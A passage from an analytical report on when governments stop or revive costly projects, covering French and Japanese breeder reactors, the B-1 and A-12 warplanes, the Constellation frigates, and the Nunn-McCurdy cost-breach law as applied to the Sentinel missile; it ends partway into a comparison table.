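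Closing Superphénix was the better choice unless the reactor could run far better than it ever had, or its research was worth the annual loss. Its defenders' best argument came from 1996, its last year of operation, when it generated almost half of its lifetime output. Engineers may finally have solved its problems, and closing it could not recover the construction money. But the national auditors put its running costs at 1.7 billion francs a year and valued its electricity at 0.25 francs per kilowatt-hour, so it had to run at about 65% of its capacity to cover those costs. In 1996 it ran at about 35% at most and lost about 800 million francs or more. The cleanup costs don't affect this comparison much, because France would eventually have had to pay them anyway.

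Defenders of Superphénix thought the research was valuable. In a question to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the deputy Guy Teissier called the reactor a unique tool for developing fast breeder reactors on an industrial scale. He also asked what France would owe to foreign partners, who held 49% of the company that owned it.

Superphénix was already idle when Jospin, a Socialist, became prime minister in June 1997. The Conseil d'État had annulled its license again that February. The outgoing conservative government had not signed a decree to let it restart as a power station, as Jospin's ministers pointed out in an answer to the Assemblée nationale. Jospin needed the Greens for his majority, and closing the reactor was the first item in their platform. His government told the Assemblée nationale that its reasons were economic and had nothing to do with safety. But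 the economic evidence was more than a decade old, so the new coalition best explains the timing.

Jospin's Green environment minister, Dominique Voynet, also gave people inside the industry someone to blame. Mycle Schneider, who wrote the French chapter for Cochran and colleagues, advised her office. He recalls a senior director of EDF, the state electricity company, asking him to tell her that she had a lot of support within the company, though it couldn't say so publicly. Schneider was a longtime critic of the program, so he is not a neutral witness. If he is right, some managers had wanted to stop for years but preferred to let an outsider take responsibility.

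Monju, in Fukui prefecture on the Sea of Japan, started up in 1994. In December 1995 sodium leaked and caught fire. Nobody was hurt, but the operator tried to hide the extent of the damage. The reactor didn't run again until May 2010, and a few months later refueling equipment fell into the reactor vessel. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan set up a new nuclear regulator. In November 2015 the regulator found the operator not competent to run Monju, according to World Nuclear News' *Monju decommissioning plan approved*.

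Maintaining Monju cost 20 billion yen a year, according to DW's *Japan pulls plug on experimental nuclear reactor* (2016). If that figure held throughout, Japan spent about 420 billion yen on the reactor in the 21 years after the leak, though it was idle for most of that time. The government finally compared the cost of restarting Monju, more than $4.5 billion over at least eight years, with the cost of dismantling it, about $3.2 billion (American Nuclear Society, *Japan Gives Up on Monju*). This comparison understates the case for stopping, because restarting the reactor could delay the $3.2 billion dismantling cost but not avoid it.

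The 1995 accident stopped the Monju reactor, but the project continued. One reason may be that Monju was part of a larger policy of reprocessing used fuel to provide plutonium for breeders, and giving it up would have raised doubts about that policy too. Fukui prefecture also had an interest in keeping the reactor. Its governor called the closure "totally unacceptable", World Nuclear News reported, and the government promised the prefecture a new research reactor.

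The regulator's finding and the stricter rules after Fukushima did the most to force a decision on Monju in 2016, so an accident at another plant had a greater effect than Monju's own. No new party had come to power that year, and Abe's Liberal Democrats had governed Japan for most of Monju's life.

The Japanese cabinet stopped the Monju reactor without having to admit that the original idea had been wrong. In September 2016 it decided to decommission the reactor but reaffirmed its commitment to the nuclear fuel cycle (The Japan Times, 2016). *Japan Confirms Monju Decommissioning At Cost Of $3.2 Billion* (Dalton, 2016) reports that in December the cabinet blamed poor management and said the technology was not the problem. In Simonson and Staw's experiments, people became more willing to drop a losing choice when failure was less threatening to them, and the cabinet's explanation could have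 had the same effect. But it also left officials free to start another reactor. Takubo (2017) quotes ministers saying that the policy of developing a fast reactor "has not changed at all". They planned to join a French project, which France shelved in 2019.

### Insurance against scarcity

The best argument for breeders was that they would be insurance in case uranium ran out. In a 1975 debate in the Congressional Record, a senator named breeders, solar power and fusion as three energy sources that might last indefinitely. Nobody yet knew which would work at an acceptable cost, so he wanted research on all three. Insurance can be worth buying even if it is never needed, so the fact that uranium stayed cheap doesn't refute this argument.

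But Clinch River was an expensive way to buy this insurance. The United States had a separate breeder research program, and the 1977 bill that gave Clinch River $150 million provided $333 million for that research, according to the League of Conservation Voters. By 1983 even Reagan's energy secretary, Donald Hodel, had said publicly that cancelling Clinch River would not close off the breeder option. Congress could therefore put off a demonstration plant without deciding whether the country would ever need breeders.

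This probably made the vote easier to win, but the stop lasted. American officials tried twice to revive fast reactors, but Congress ended funding for the first attempt in 1994, and the Obama administration abandoned plans to commercialize the second. Both times, supporters had to persuade politicians to pay for a technology that was still much more expensive than ordinary reactors. Germany and France have not replaced Kalkar or Superphénix either.

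Breeder reactors are worth more as insurance against uranium shortages to a country that has little uranium or expects trouble importing it. India planned its nuclear program around breeders from the 1950s because it knew of only small uranium deposits at home. It hoped to have a 500-megawatt prototype running by 2010 but didn't begin loading fuel until March 2024. Russia has run one large fast reactor since 1980 and connected a second, the BN-800, to its grid in 2015. For decades it fueled such reactors mainly with enriched uranium, so they did little to show that breeding plutonium was practical. China considered buying two Russian-designed breeders, and in 2017 it began building one of its own.

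These three governments have continued despite the high costs that led others to stop. In *The slow death of fast reactors*, a critical survey from shortly before Monju closed, Green counted only five fast reactors operating in the world, three of them experimental. Cochran and colleagues had found that none came close to competing with ordinary reactors on cost. That is a strong objection if the aim is cheap electricity, but a weaker one if a government will pay extra to avoid depending on foreign uranium or wants the plutonium for weapons. France used its earlier breeder, Phénix, to produce some plutonium for its arsenal.

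## The B-1 and A-12 warplanes: one cancellation reversed, one that held

The House voted to revive the American supersonic transport eight weeks after Congress stopped it, but the cost of restarting it helped defeat the attempt. President Carter stopped production of the B-1 bomber in June 1977, but Ronald Reagan revived the program in 1981 by ordering 100 of the planes. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers, in January 1991, and it was never revived.

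### Why Carter stopped the B-1

The Air Force wanted the B-1 to replace the B-52, a 1950s bomber, for carrying nuclear weapons into the Soviet Union. It would cruise high to save fuel, then drop low to avoid Soviet radar. When Gerald Ford left office in January 1977, his long-range budget included 244 B-1s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* (2006).

In 1976, Carter told the Democratic platform committee that the B-1 was a waste of taxpayers' money. Most observers expected him to cancel it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. But TIME's *Carter's Big Decision* reports that he gave nearly everyone involved in the decision the impression that he would change his mind. Two days before he announced his decision, the House voted 243 to 178 to keep the production money.

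Carter cancelled the B-1 mainly because a cheaper substitute had appeared. Each B-1 would cost more than $100 million, while a cruise missile cost less than $1 million and the old B-52s could launch it without flying deep into Soviet territory. The Michigan Daily's *Carter halts B-1 production* (1977) reported him saying that his campaign statements hadn't governed the decision, though they may still have made it easier. An opponent of the bomber recalls in Responsible Statecraft that Carter could point to the party platform, and that campaigners regularly reminded him of it.

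The timing also favored stopping. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski) to President Carter*, Zbigniew Brzezinski told Carter that Rockwell, the manufacturer, was tooling up under an unusual contract that limited what the government would owe for canceling if he decided by June 30. After that, a court might have to settle the amount. A week later Brzezinski added that 35,000 people were working on the bomber, and that in two years there would be more than 50,000, with 15 to 20 aircraft built. British ministers never had a comparable date by which they could leave Concorde at a limited cost.

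Brzezinski himself leaned toward a delay of several years. Tests during that time would show whether the B-1 could jam Soviet radar and whether the Air Force could build aircraft that radar could hardly detect. If the B-1 proved to be the wrong choice, the country might avoid "a 25 billion dollar mistake". A Pentagon study had also found that starting a year late and building four bombers a month would cost less than starting at once and building two a month.

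### What survived the decision

Carter ended production of the B-1 but let development continue. He told reporters that he might have to change his mind if relations with the Soviet Union deteriorated drastically, so his decision was closer to a pause than a halt. Rockwell had built three prototypes and finished a fourth with money from Congress. Bodilly (1993), in *Case Study of Risk Management in the USAF B-1B Bomber Program*, writes that the four aircraft flew more than 2,000 hours of tests. The tests proved the airframe and engines, but the electronics were still incomplete.

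Congress had already funded three more bombers when Carter asked it in July to take back $462 million in production money. Congress didn't agree within the 45 days the law allowed, so he had to release the money. That October, Pentagon officials told GAO that stopping and restarting production would waste about $100 million (GAO, 1977). The cancellation had put more than 8,000 people out of work, and Rockwell would need about 60 days to restart production.

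Without waiting for the Pentagon to ask, Rockwell offered to build two bombers for up to $680 million, roughly what it had expected to charge for three. Boeing, by contrast, had seemed almost relieved to lose the supersonic transport. Congress finally canceled the funding early in 1978, and Rockwell never built the extra prototypes.

The Air Force meanwhile looked for another way to get a bomber, and in September 1977 it proposed the FB-111H, a largely new aircraft based on an existing one. A Senate committee planned to give the project $20 million. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Office of Management and Budget (Lance)*, Lance warned Carter that this small step could lead to a program of $7–10 billion that would be "extremely difficult to stop". He advised spending only enough on the B-1 to preserve the option of producing it, and Carter agreed. The White House understood that a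 little research money can build support for production, but it also wanted a fallback in case cruise missiles performed poorly, and the B-1 was a better aircraft than the FB-111H.

Supporters in Congress kept the B-1 alive partly by changing its purpose. Rockwell proposed a fixed-wing version that would launch cruise missiles, the weapon that had replaced the bomber, from a distance. In May 1980 the House voted 297 to 119 against cutting $200 million for this version, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980). The Senate Armed Services Committee preferred a stretched FB-111 with engines developed for the B-1. Some of its members went along with this because they hoped to turn the House's missile carrier back into a true bomber when the two chambers negotiated. The final law required the Pentagon to have a new bomber in service by 1987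 and listed the B-1 among the candidates, but didn't choose an aircraft.

### Reagan's order for 100

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, which arguably met Carter's condition for reconsidering. The next month a congressman asked him to reverse the B-1 cancellation, but he refused. He had a good reason, since the Air Force was secretly developing a stealth bomber that promised to be much harder to detect. He may also have been reluctant to admit a mistake, because self-justification can make people defend a cancellation as stubbornly as they would defend a program. We can't tell from the evidence how much of his refusal came from that motive and how much from confidence in stealth.

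Reagan had campaigned for the B-1, but his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, hesitated because the stealth bomber would replace it within a few years and estimates of its cost differed. Bodilly reports that the Air Force's bomber command expected 100 aircraft to cost $27 billion in 1981 dollars, while the audit office and the White House budget office expected $30–40 billion. Weinberger agreed to the B-1 after Rockwell committed to $20.5 billion. Reagan chose the B-1 in July 1981, and officials then had to fit the program to that price. Among other changes, they removed spare parts and support equipment from the program so that the Air Force could buy them separately.

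| | Plan in 1977 | Plan in 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| B-1 bombers | 244 | 100 |
| Program cost | about $25 billion | no more than $20.5 billion in 1981 dollars |
| Cost per bomber | just over $100 million | $205 million |
| Stealth bombers as well | none | 132, of which Northrop built 21 |

Consumer prices rose by about half between 1977 and 1981, so each bomber cost roughly a third more in real terms. That increase is only a rough guide to how much stopping the program raised the price, because the new B-1B was heavier and had better electronics, and the Air Force was spreading fixed costs over fewer aircraft. The 1977 figures may also have included some future inflation.

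The revival was fast in large part because the four companies that had worked on the original bomber were still available. They got the new contracts without bidding because a competition would have taken too long. The first B-1B flew in October 1984, and the Air Force received the last in May 1988. At the peak in 1985, 60,000 people in 48 states worked on the bomber, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Maligned B-1 Bomber Now Proving Its Worth*.

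Congress had capped the B-1's cost, set a deadline and made Reagan guarantee both in writing. Managers met the deadline and stayed close to the budget, but they let performance slip. Weinberger testified that he asked at his briefings every two weeks whether the program was on time and within budget. The Air Force had wanted the bomber's defensive electronics to deal with the top 50 threats but settled for 11. A trigger based on cost alone, like the one in the Nunn-McCurdy law on weapons spending, could also lead managers to let performance slip.

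It is still debatable whether the revival was worth the money. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, said the decision had been "a close call" in 1977 but wasn't close at all by 1981, because Soviet defenses had improved. The Air Force later stopped using the B-1B for nuclear missions. The plane proved useful for conventional bombing in Afghanistan and Iraq, though Reagan hadn't bought it for that purpose.

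### How bad news about the A-12 stayed hidden

General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas were developing the A-12 under a contract with a fixed ceiling of about $4.8 billion. In December 1989, Cheney ordered a review of four aircraft programs, including the A-12. He told Congress on April 26, 1990, that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that its development would stay under the ceiling. Five weeks later, according to GAO's *Navy's A-12 Avenger*, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be significantly late, that the aircraft would miss some of its specifications, and that the cost would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

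Others had known about the trouble for some time. According to *How the A-12 Went Down* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a Pentagon analyst detected a possible overrun in about 1989, but the Navy's program manager kept describing the aircraft as on track until after Cheney's review. Some Pentagon staff who knew of the problems were reluctant to challenge their superiors, and nobody acted on one report, which ended up in a file. Secrecy made the problems easier to ignore, because few people had permission to look closely at a stealth aircraft.

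The Navy's deputy general counsel, Chester Paul Beach, investigated at the Navy's request and found that the contractors had discovered growing gaps between their plans and their actual costs and progress, but hadn't alerted the Navy in good time. Better accounting probably wouldn't have solved this. Quentin Fleming, who wrote a handbook on the systems contractors use to track costs, thought both companies' systems were working well but that the program's most senior managers apparently hadn't used them. Antonio and Edwards (2000) quote his remarks in an online discussion of the case.

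The contract also gave people a reason to overlook problems. It included six design and management reviews at which the Navy could check progress before going further, but passing a review also released money the Navy had withheld from the contractors. In December 1989, the month Cheney ordered his own review, the Navy accepted one of the design reviews even though the contractors hadn't finished the work, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1992). A review is a weak trigger for stopping a program if failing it cuts off a struggling contractor's cash and the reviewers want the program to survive.

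The secretary of the Navy approved Beach's findings on November 29, 1990. John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, lost his job two weeks later, after the department's inspector general reported that he had erred in managing the overrun. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) puts part of the responsibility on a career official who supervised the Pentagon's cost analysts. Abba was the senior analyst under that official, so he knew the office well but isn't a disinterested witness.

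Escalation of commitment requires that the decision-maker has seen some evidence of failure. Until June 1990, Cheney supported the failing A-12 program without having seen that evidence, while officials and contractors below him had seen it and carried on. Replacing him with a defense secretary who felt no responsibility for the A-12 would have changed nothing as long as the reports didn't reach the new secretary either.

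### Cheney's cancellation and 23 years in court

Cheney cancelled the A-12 on January 7, 1991, saying nobody could tell him what it would cost or when it would be ready. The Pentagon had spent about $3 billion by then, according to GAO's *National Defense* (1991). The Navy now expected the development contract to cost $7.5 billion, while the contractors expected $5.4 billion. GAO's *Naval Aviation* puts the Navy's payments under the contract at about $2.7 billion, so finishing development could have cost another $2.7–4.8 billion, less anything the contractors had already spent of their own money. The Navy would then have had to buy the aircraft, and it had already raised the price of each one by cutting its planned purchase from 858 to 620.

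Cheney could have raised the price ceiling, but that would have shown other contractors that a fixed price was negotiable if they delayed admitting they couldn't meet it. A government faces the same problem when it promises never to build levees on a flood plain. Cheney held to the fixed price, and the contractors' late warning probably made that easier, because he could say that they and the Navy had misled him.

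The Navy ended the contract "for default", meaning the contractors had failed to do what they had promised. It demanded $1.35 billion back for unfinished work. GAO's *A-12 Default Termination Issues* explains that the government would instead owe the contractors much more if a court decided that the Navy had ended the contract for its own convenience. The contractors sued in June 1991 to get that ruling, and the Navy agreed to wait for its money.

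In 1998 a trial judge awarded the contractors about $1.2 billion, but an appeals court overturned the decision, and the case went back and forth between the two courts. The contractors argued that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth from earlier secret aircraft, and the government replied that the subject was too secret for a court to examine. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that when secrecy makes such a dispute impossible to judge, the courts should leave the money with whichever side holds it. The two sides settled in January 2014, and General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, each gave the Navy aircraft or shipbuilding credits worth about $200 million.

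When Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, the government could have ended up anywhere between recovering $1.35 billion and owing about $1.2 billion, before interest. British ministers faced similar uncertainty over Concorde and stayed in the project. In their worst case, leaving would have cost as much as staying, and Britain would have had no aircraft. Cheney's worst case was less than half of the lowest estimate for finishing development, so he could afford to cancel without knowing how the lawsuit would end.

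### Why only the B-1 came back

| | B-1 | A-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped it | President Carter | Defense Secretary Cheney |
| That person's earlier role | had campaigned against it | had inherited it, then defended it to Congress |
| What remained | four flying prototypes, development money, a manufacturer eager to resume | no assembled aircraft, contractors suing the government |
| Substitute | cruise missiles on B-52s | improved F/A-18s |
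| The Soviet threat afterward | seemed to grow | largely disappeared |

Both programs had a substitute, so having one isn't enough to make a cancellation last. The quality of the substitute may not matter much either. The F/A-18 wasn't a stealth aircraft and couldn't fly as far as the Navy had wanted the A-12 to, but few people campaigned to bring the A-12 back. It probably helped that McDonnell Douglas, one of the two companies with the most reason to want a revival, built the F/A-18 and was about to earn money from it.

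Personal responsibility doesn't explain the difference. Cheney had vouched for the A-12 in public, which should have made him more reluctant than Carter to cancel, yet his cancellation was the one that held. Reagan took office having promised to reverse the B-1 cancellation, while Bill Clinton had made no such promise about the A-12.

The change in the Soviet threat and the survival of the prototypes both helped the B-1, though two cases can't show how much each contributed. The invasion of Afghanistan seems to explain why Congress wanted a new bomber by 1987, and the prototypes why Reagan chose the B-1, since the stealth bomber was about ten years away. If Carter had scrapped the aircraft and ended development, Reagan would probably still have bought a bomber, but perhaps the stretched FB-111.

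The default ruling also made the A-12 harder to revive, because the Navy would have had to rehire two companies while telling a court that they could not do the job.

### The Constellation frigates

The Navy's most recent large cancellation left more of the program intact. In April 2020, the Navy hired Fincantieri, an Italian shipbuilder with a yard in Wisconsin, to build the Constellation class of frigates, warships smaller than destroyers. It chose an existing Italian design to save time and then changed much of it. The design gained 759 tons, and the program fell 36 months behind schedule. On November 25, 2025, Navy Secretary John Phelan cancelled four of the six ships on order. The Navy had once planned to buy 20. Fincantieri hadn't begun building any of the four cancelled ships, according to *Navy announces 'strategic shift' away from Constellation frigate* (Wilson, 2025).

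Phelan had started the job that year and had no earlier decision to defend. He argued that a frigate cost 80% as much as a destroyer and could do 60% as much. Breaking Defense reported that Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, praised him and blamed "Biden-era design changes". Like Cheney, Phelan could blame other people for the failure, but he didn't blame the contractor.

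Because of that, the Navy negotiated an ending "for the Navy's convenience", as The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Cuts Constellation-Class Frigate, But Pledges Support for FMG* explains. It therefore gave up any claim that the contractor had defaulted, the issue it had litigated for 23 years over the A-12. The yard kept the first two ships, which keep its workforce employed, although Phelan said they remained under review. A year later Fincantieri was still building them.

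This was a cheaper way to avoid a lawsuit, and it kept in business a supplier that wants to return. By September 2026 the Navy was again looking at foreign designs, and Trevithick (2026), in *Shipbuilder Behind Failed Constellation Class Wants Back Into The U.S. Navy Frigate Business*, reported that Fincantieri was proposing another new frigate. The Navy's own replacement is a smaller ship based on a Coast Guard cutter. The Navy plans to buy 79 by 2056, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the early ones to cost about $1.5 billion each, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网, in *美军护卫舰项目采购量大幅增加，30年内买79艘* (2026). The first version will have no vertical missile launchers, so it will have little defense against aircraft beyond close range. If the Navy decides it needs more, a yard in Wisconsin will have two frigates from the earlier program and a workforce that knows how to build them.

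## The Nunn-McCurdy law: a legal trigger for ending weapons programs

Carter and Cheney each decided when a weapon was no longer worth continuing. The Nunn-McCurdy law is an attempt to set that point in advance. Since 1982 it has required the Pentagon to tell Congress when the cost of each aircraft, ship or missile in a major program rises by more than a set percentage. Since 2009 it has also required the defense secretary to end a program with very steep cost growth, unless the secretary certifies in writing that it should continue. Schwartz explains in *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2011) that Congress added this presumption of termination because the Pentagon wasn't ending programs with chronic overruns.

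### From a cost report to a termination

The law covers the Pentagon's largest programs, roughly those with development costs above $525 million or procurement costs above $3 billion at 2020 prices. The Pentagon tracks two unit costs for each program. Program acquisition unit cost is the total cost of developing and buying the weapon, including military construction, divided by the number of units. Procurement unit cost covers only the buying. The U.S. Code sets two levels of breach, and a program reaches one when the percentage growth in either unit cost, excluding inflation, exceeds the threshold for that level.

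| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

The original baseline is the official estimate from before development began, and the current baseline is the latest approved revision.

Program managers report unit costs every quarter to their service's head of acquisition. If that official finds a breach, the Pentagon must notify Congress, normally within 45 days of the end of the quarter. A significant breach requires nothing beyond reporting. After a critical breach, the Pentagon must identify the cause and estimate what it would cost to finish the program as planned, to finish it with looser requirements, or to buy something else. The secretary must then terminate the program or, within 60 days of the due date for a detailed cost report, certify five findings listed in the U.S. Code:

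- The program is essential to national security.
- No alternative would provide acceptable capability at less cost.
- The Pentagon's director of cost assessment considers the new estimates reasonable.
- The program matters more than the programs that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its managers can control its costs.

If the secretary doesn't send the certification, the Pentagon can't commit money to the program's major contracts. Until December 2025, an alternative had to meet the "joint military requirement", a formal statement of what the armed services need. Congress has since deleted those words, as the amended text in PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold* shows. The secretary now has more room to decide which alternatives are acceptable.

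A secretary who certifies a program must also restructure it and withdraw its most recent milestone approval, the formal permission to enter a stage such as development. The Pentagon can't sign new contracts for the program until it grants a new approval, except contracts that the official responsible for approvals decides are necessary for the restructuring.

The thresholds measure cost growth since an old estimate. That growth is good evidence that something went wrong, but it doesn't show whether finishing the program is worthwhile. The reassessment comes closer to the forward-looking test because it covers the cost of completing the program and of the alternatives. But none of the findings compares that cost with what the finished weapon would be worth, so a secretary can call a program essential however much it costs.

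### How quantities and baselines change the result

Suppose the Air Force plans to buy 100 missiles. Development will cost $2 billion and each missile another $80 million, so the program will cost $10 billion, or $100 million per missile.

| | Development | Procurement | Missiles | Program cost per missile | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | $2 billion | $8 billion | 100 | $100 million | none |
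| Costs rise | $3 billion | $9.6 billion | 100 | $126 million | critical |
| Order shrinks | $2 billion | $3.2 billion | 40 | $130 million | critical |
| Development cost and order both double | $4 billion | $16 billion | 200 | $100 million | none |

When costs rise, procurement unit cost goes up by 20%, but program cost per missile goes up by 26%, so the breach is critical. When the order shrinks, the total bill falls by almost half, but the Air Force spreads the same development cost over fewer missiles, so program cost per missile rises even though nothing has gone wrong with the missile. In the last row, development has cost twice as much as promised, but the larger order keeps the overrun from showing up in the cost per missile.

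The Army cut its order for Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, from 30,000 to 6,264. According to GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), the shell's unit cost rose by nearly 200% while the program's total cost fell by 36%. GAO also found nine programs that had never breached the law's thresholds but would have had critical breaches if the thresholds had applied to research and development costs alone.

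A smaller order can itself be a sign of trouble, though. The Pentagon said the DDG-1000 destroyer breached the law's cost threshold because the order fell from ten ships to three, not because of poor performance. But officials had cut the order partly because they doubted they could afford the ships. The program had also relied on ten new technologies, four of them immature at the start.

The Pentagon could once avoid breaches by revising the baseline. Suppose the cost per missile rises from $100 million to $120 million, then to $140 million and $160 million, and officials adopt a new baseline after each of the first two increases. The increases are 20%, 17% and 14%, so none reaches 25%, although the final cost is 60% above the original baseline. Congress closed this loophole in 2006 by adding the original baseline as a second benchmark. The missile would now have a critical breach at $150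 million.

But after a critical breach, the Pentagon may also revise the original baseline. If the secretary certifies the program at $160 million and officials adopt that figure for both baselines, the next critical breach won't come until the estimate reaches $200 million, twice the first estimate.

### How many programs breached, and how many ended

Between 1997 and 2009, 47 of the Pentagon's 134 major programs breached the Nunn-McCurdy limits at least once. GAO counted 74 breaches, 39 critical and 35 significant. The Pentagon declined to recertify only two programs, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter and a Navy missile defense system. It also ended at least five others that had breached, including the Comanche helicopter, but GAO couldn't tell whether the breach was the reason. If there were no others, breaches led to termination for between 4% and 15% of the 47 programs.

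That is a low rate, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the presumption of termination, because Congress added the presumption only in May 2009 and at least 66 of the 74 breaches came before that year. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives Pentagon figures for the ten years beginning in 2012, when there were 12 critical and 12 significant breaches. It doesn't give the number of certifications or terminations, so we can't tell from these totals whether the presumption made the Pentagon more willing to end programs.

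Breaches fell from 5.7 a year in the earlier period to 2.4 in the later one. The 2006 change probably explains part of this fall. Programs that had revised their baselines for years now had to report growth since their original estimates, and there were 27 breaches in 2005 and 2006. Without those two years, the earlier average would have been 4.3.

Some spending has also moved to projects that may be exempt from Nunn-McCurdy reporting. The Pentagon now runs more of its development through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for projects meant to take no more than five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts planned spending on 23 of the most expensive of these projects at $49 billion or more. Congress narrowed another gap in 2024, when it told the Pentagon to apply similar rules to highly classified programs.

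The number of breaches also depends on when officials are willing to admit higher costs. It was high in 2001 and 2009, the first years of new administrations. GAO attributes this partly to missing reports during the transitions. But in 2001 the Pentagon's new leaders also adopted higher independent estimates for several programs, much as California banks wrote off more bad loans after their senior executives left.

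Counts of critical breaches don't include the law's effects before a breach. If a service cancels a program at 20% over its baseline because it fears a critical breach, the law has influenced that decision, but the program won't be counted. Nor will a program whose manager finds real savings in time. The Pentagon's Joint Staff encourages early action with a "trip wire", a review of some programs when their costs grow 10% over the current baseline or 25% over the original.

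Managers can also stay under the threshold by making the weapon worse, as the B-1B's managers did to meet its cost cap. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) reports analysts' concerns that managers can take steps to avoid reporting a breach, and that the law doesn't cover the cost of operating a weapon. The totals don't show whether breaches fell because management improved, weapons became less ambitious, or managers got better at avoiding reports.

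### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile that has stood in silos in the western United States for about 50 years. When development began in September 2020, the estimated cost was about $78 billion, according to The Washington Times (2026). On January 18, 2024, the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel had a critical breach. On July 8, the Department of Defense announced that the program would continue and would cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate, even after "reasonable" modifications.

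Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had delegated the decision to William LaPlante, the Pentagon's head of acquisition. LaPlante also decided whether Sentinel could pass each milestone. He certified all five findings, citing "the risks of not modernizing our nuclear forces" while rivals modernized theirs. Most of the cost growth was in the launch sites and command centers, and in converting them from Minuteman.

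Self-justification doesn't explain this decision well. An earlier administration had approved the 2020 estimate, so LaPlante could have blamed that administration for the overrun. Sunk costs probably mattered little too, since development was less than four years old and most of the spending lay ahead. He may have believed that the country needed land-based missiles at almost any plausible price. But he was judging a program that his own department wanted, and the law didn't require him to persuade anyone outside it.

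The finding most open to challenge is that no cheaper alternative was acceptable. Because of Sentinel's delays, the Air Force may have to keep Minuteman III running through 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026). If the old missile can last that long, the Pentagon could perhaps have extended its life and postponed a replacement. GAO warns that parts are limited and the aging missile will be hard to maintain, so this wouldn't necessarily have been cheaper or safe. But the delay has forced the Air Force to plan on keeping Minuteman III longer, which was part of the alternative LaPlante rejected.

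LaPlante withdrew Sentinel's approval for full development, and the Air Force began to redesign the program. It had planned to reuse the Minuteman silos but found many of them too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to build 450 new ones. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that up to 120 could be on land the Air Force doesn't yet own, and that it has begun another environmental review. The $140.9 billion estimate that supported the certification was therefore for a plan the Air Force has since changed. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported that new cost figures weren't ready.

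Work on Sentinel has continued in the meantime. The Air Force broke ground on a corridor for the missile's utility lines in June 2026, according to Air Force Materiel Command. In September it stacked an inert missile upright for the first time. Stassis (2026), in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*, reports that the Air Force now expects to begin flight tests in 2027. In February, GAO had put the start of flight tests in March 2028, about four years later than first planned. The Air Force hopes to field the missile in the early 2030s, according to Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*.

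The Pentagon had still not restored the approval on December 5, 2026, 29 months after withdrawing it. Wolfe's *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (2026) reports that an official called a decision near. LaPlante's decision had also removed the program's baselines. If the Pentagon sets a new baseline of $141 billion for the same number of missiles, the next critical breach will come at about $176 billion before inflation, more than twice the 2020 estimate.

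### A trigger that its sponsor can override

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objects in *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* (2025) that the secretary can reinstate a program no matter how large its cost overrun. The required findings do little to prevent this. The Pentagon itself decides whether its program is essential, whether an alternative is acceptable and whether its managers are competent. The director of cost assessment is somewhat independent of the program but works for the secretary, and only has to find the new estimate reasonable, even if it is very high.

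Contractors can anticipate this, so the threat of termination gives them little reason to bid honestly on a weapon the Pentagon considers indispensable. The threat is more credible when the Pentagon could do without the weapon.

On a more favorable reading, the law works by forcing officials to disclose problems and restructure programs. Schwartz notes that some analysts consider it an effective reporting mechanism. On Sentinel, Congress got a much higher cost estimate and a public explanation less than six months after the Air Force reported the breach. GAO says the breach also gave the Air Force a chance to fix fundamental problems, including unsettled performance requirements and an unfinished design for the launch sites. Withdrawing the approval was a sensible remedy for that kind of failure, because a 2017 RAND study of Air Force programs, which the Congressional Research Service cites,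 found that extreme cost growth typically followed premature approval to begin full development.

There is less evidence that restructuring keeps costs down afterward. Of the 47 programs that breached between 1997 and 2009, 18 breached more than once, and a missile-warning satellite program breached four times. Most of those breaches came before the 2009 rules on restructuring, so they don't show that the current remedy fails. Disclosure can also come too late to be much use. GAO found that nearly 40% of breaches occurred after the decision to start production, when there are fewer ways to change a program.

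The law is therefore more useful for exposing and repairing troubled programs than for ending them. It resembles the minimum targets that reduced escalation in Simonson and Staw's experiments, except that the official who misses the target can excuse the miss. AI companies that set their own triggers for pausing can have the same problem if they can also waive them.

Sentinel's supporters needed only LaPlante's signature to overcome the presumption of termination. Congress could take that override away from the Pentagon by ending any program with a critical breach unless both chambers voted to continue it. Members with contractors in their districts would often vote yes, as they did for years on Clinch River, but that program's supporters had to keep winning votes and lost one in 1983.

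## When states stop: the cases compared with larger samples

When the Senate rejected Clinch River in 1983, the government had spent about 40% of what it expected the reactor to cost. The table compares that decision with seven others from earlier sections. "Share spent" is the part of the expected cost that sponsors had already paid.

| Program | Who stopped it | Had they started it? | Share spent | Closing cost | Foreign rival | Did the stop last? |
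|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
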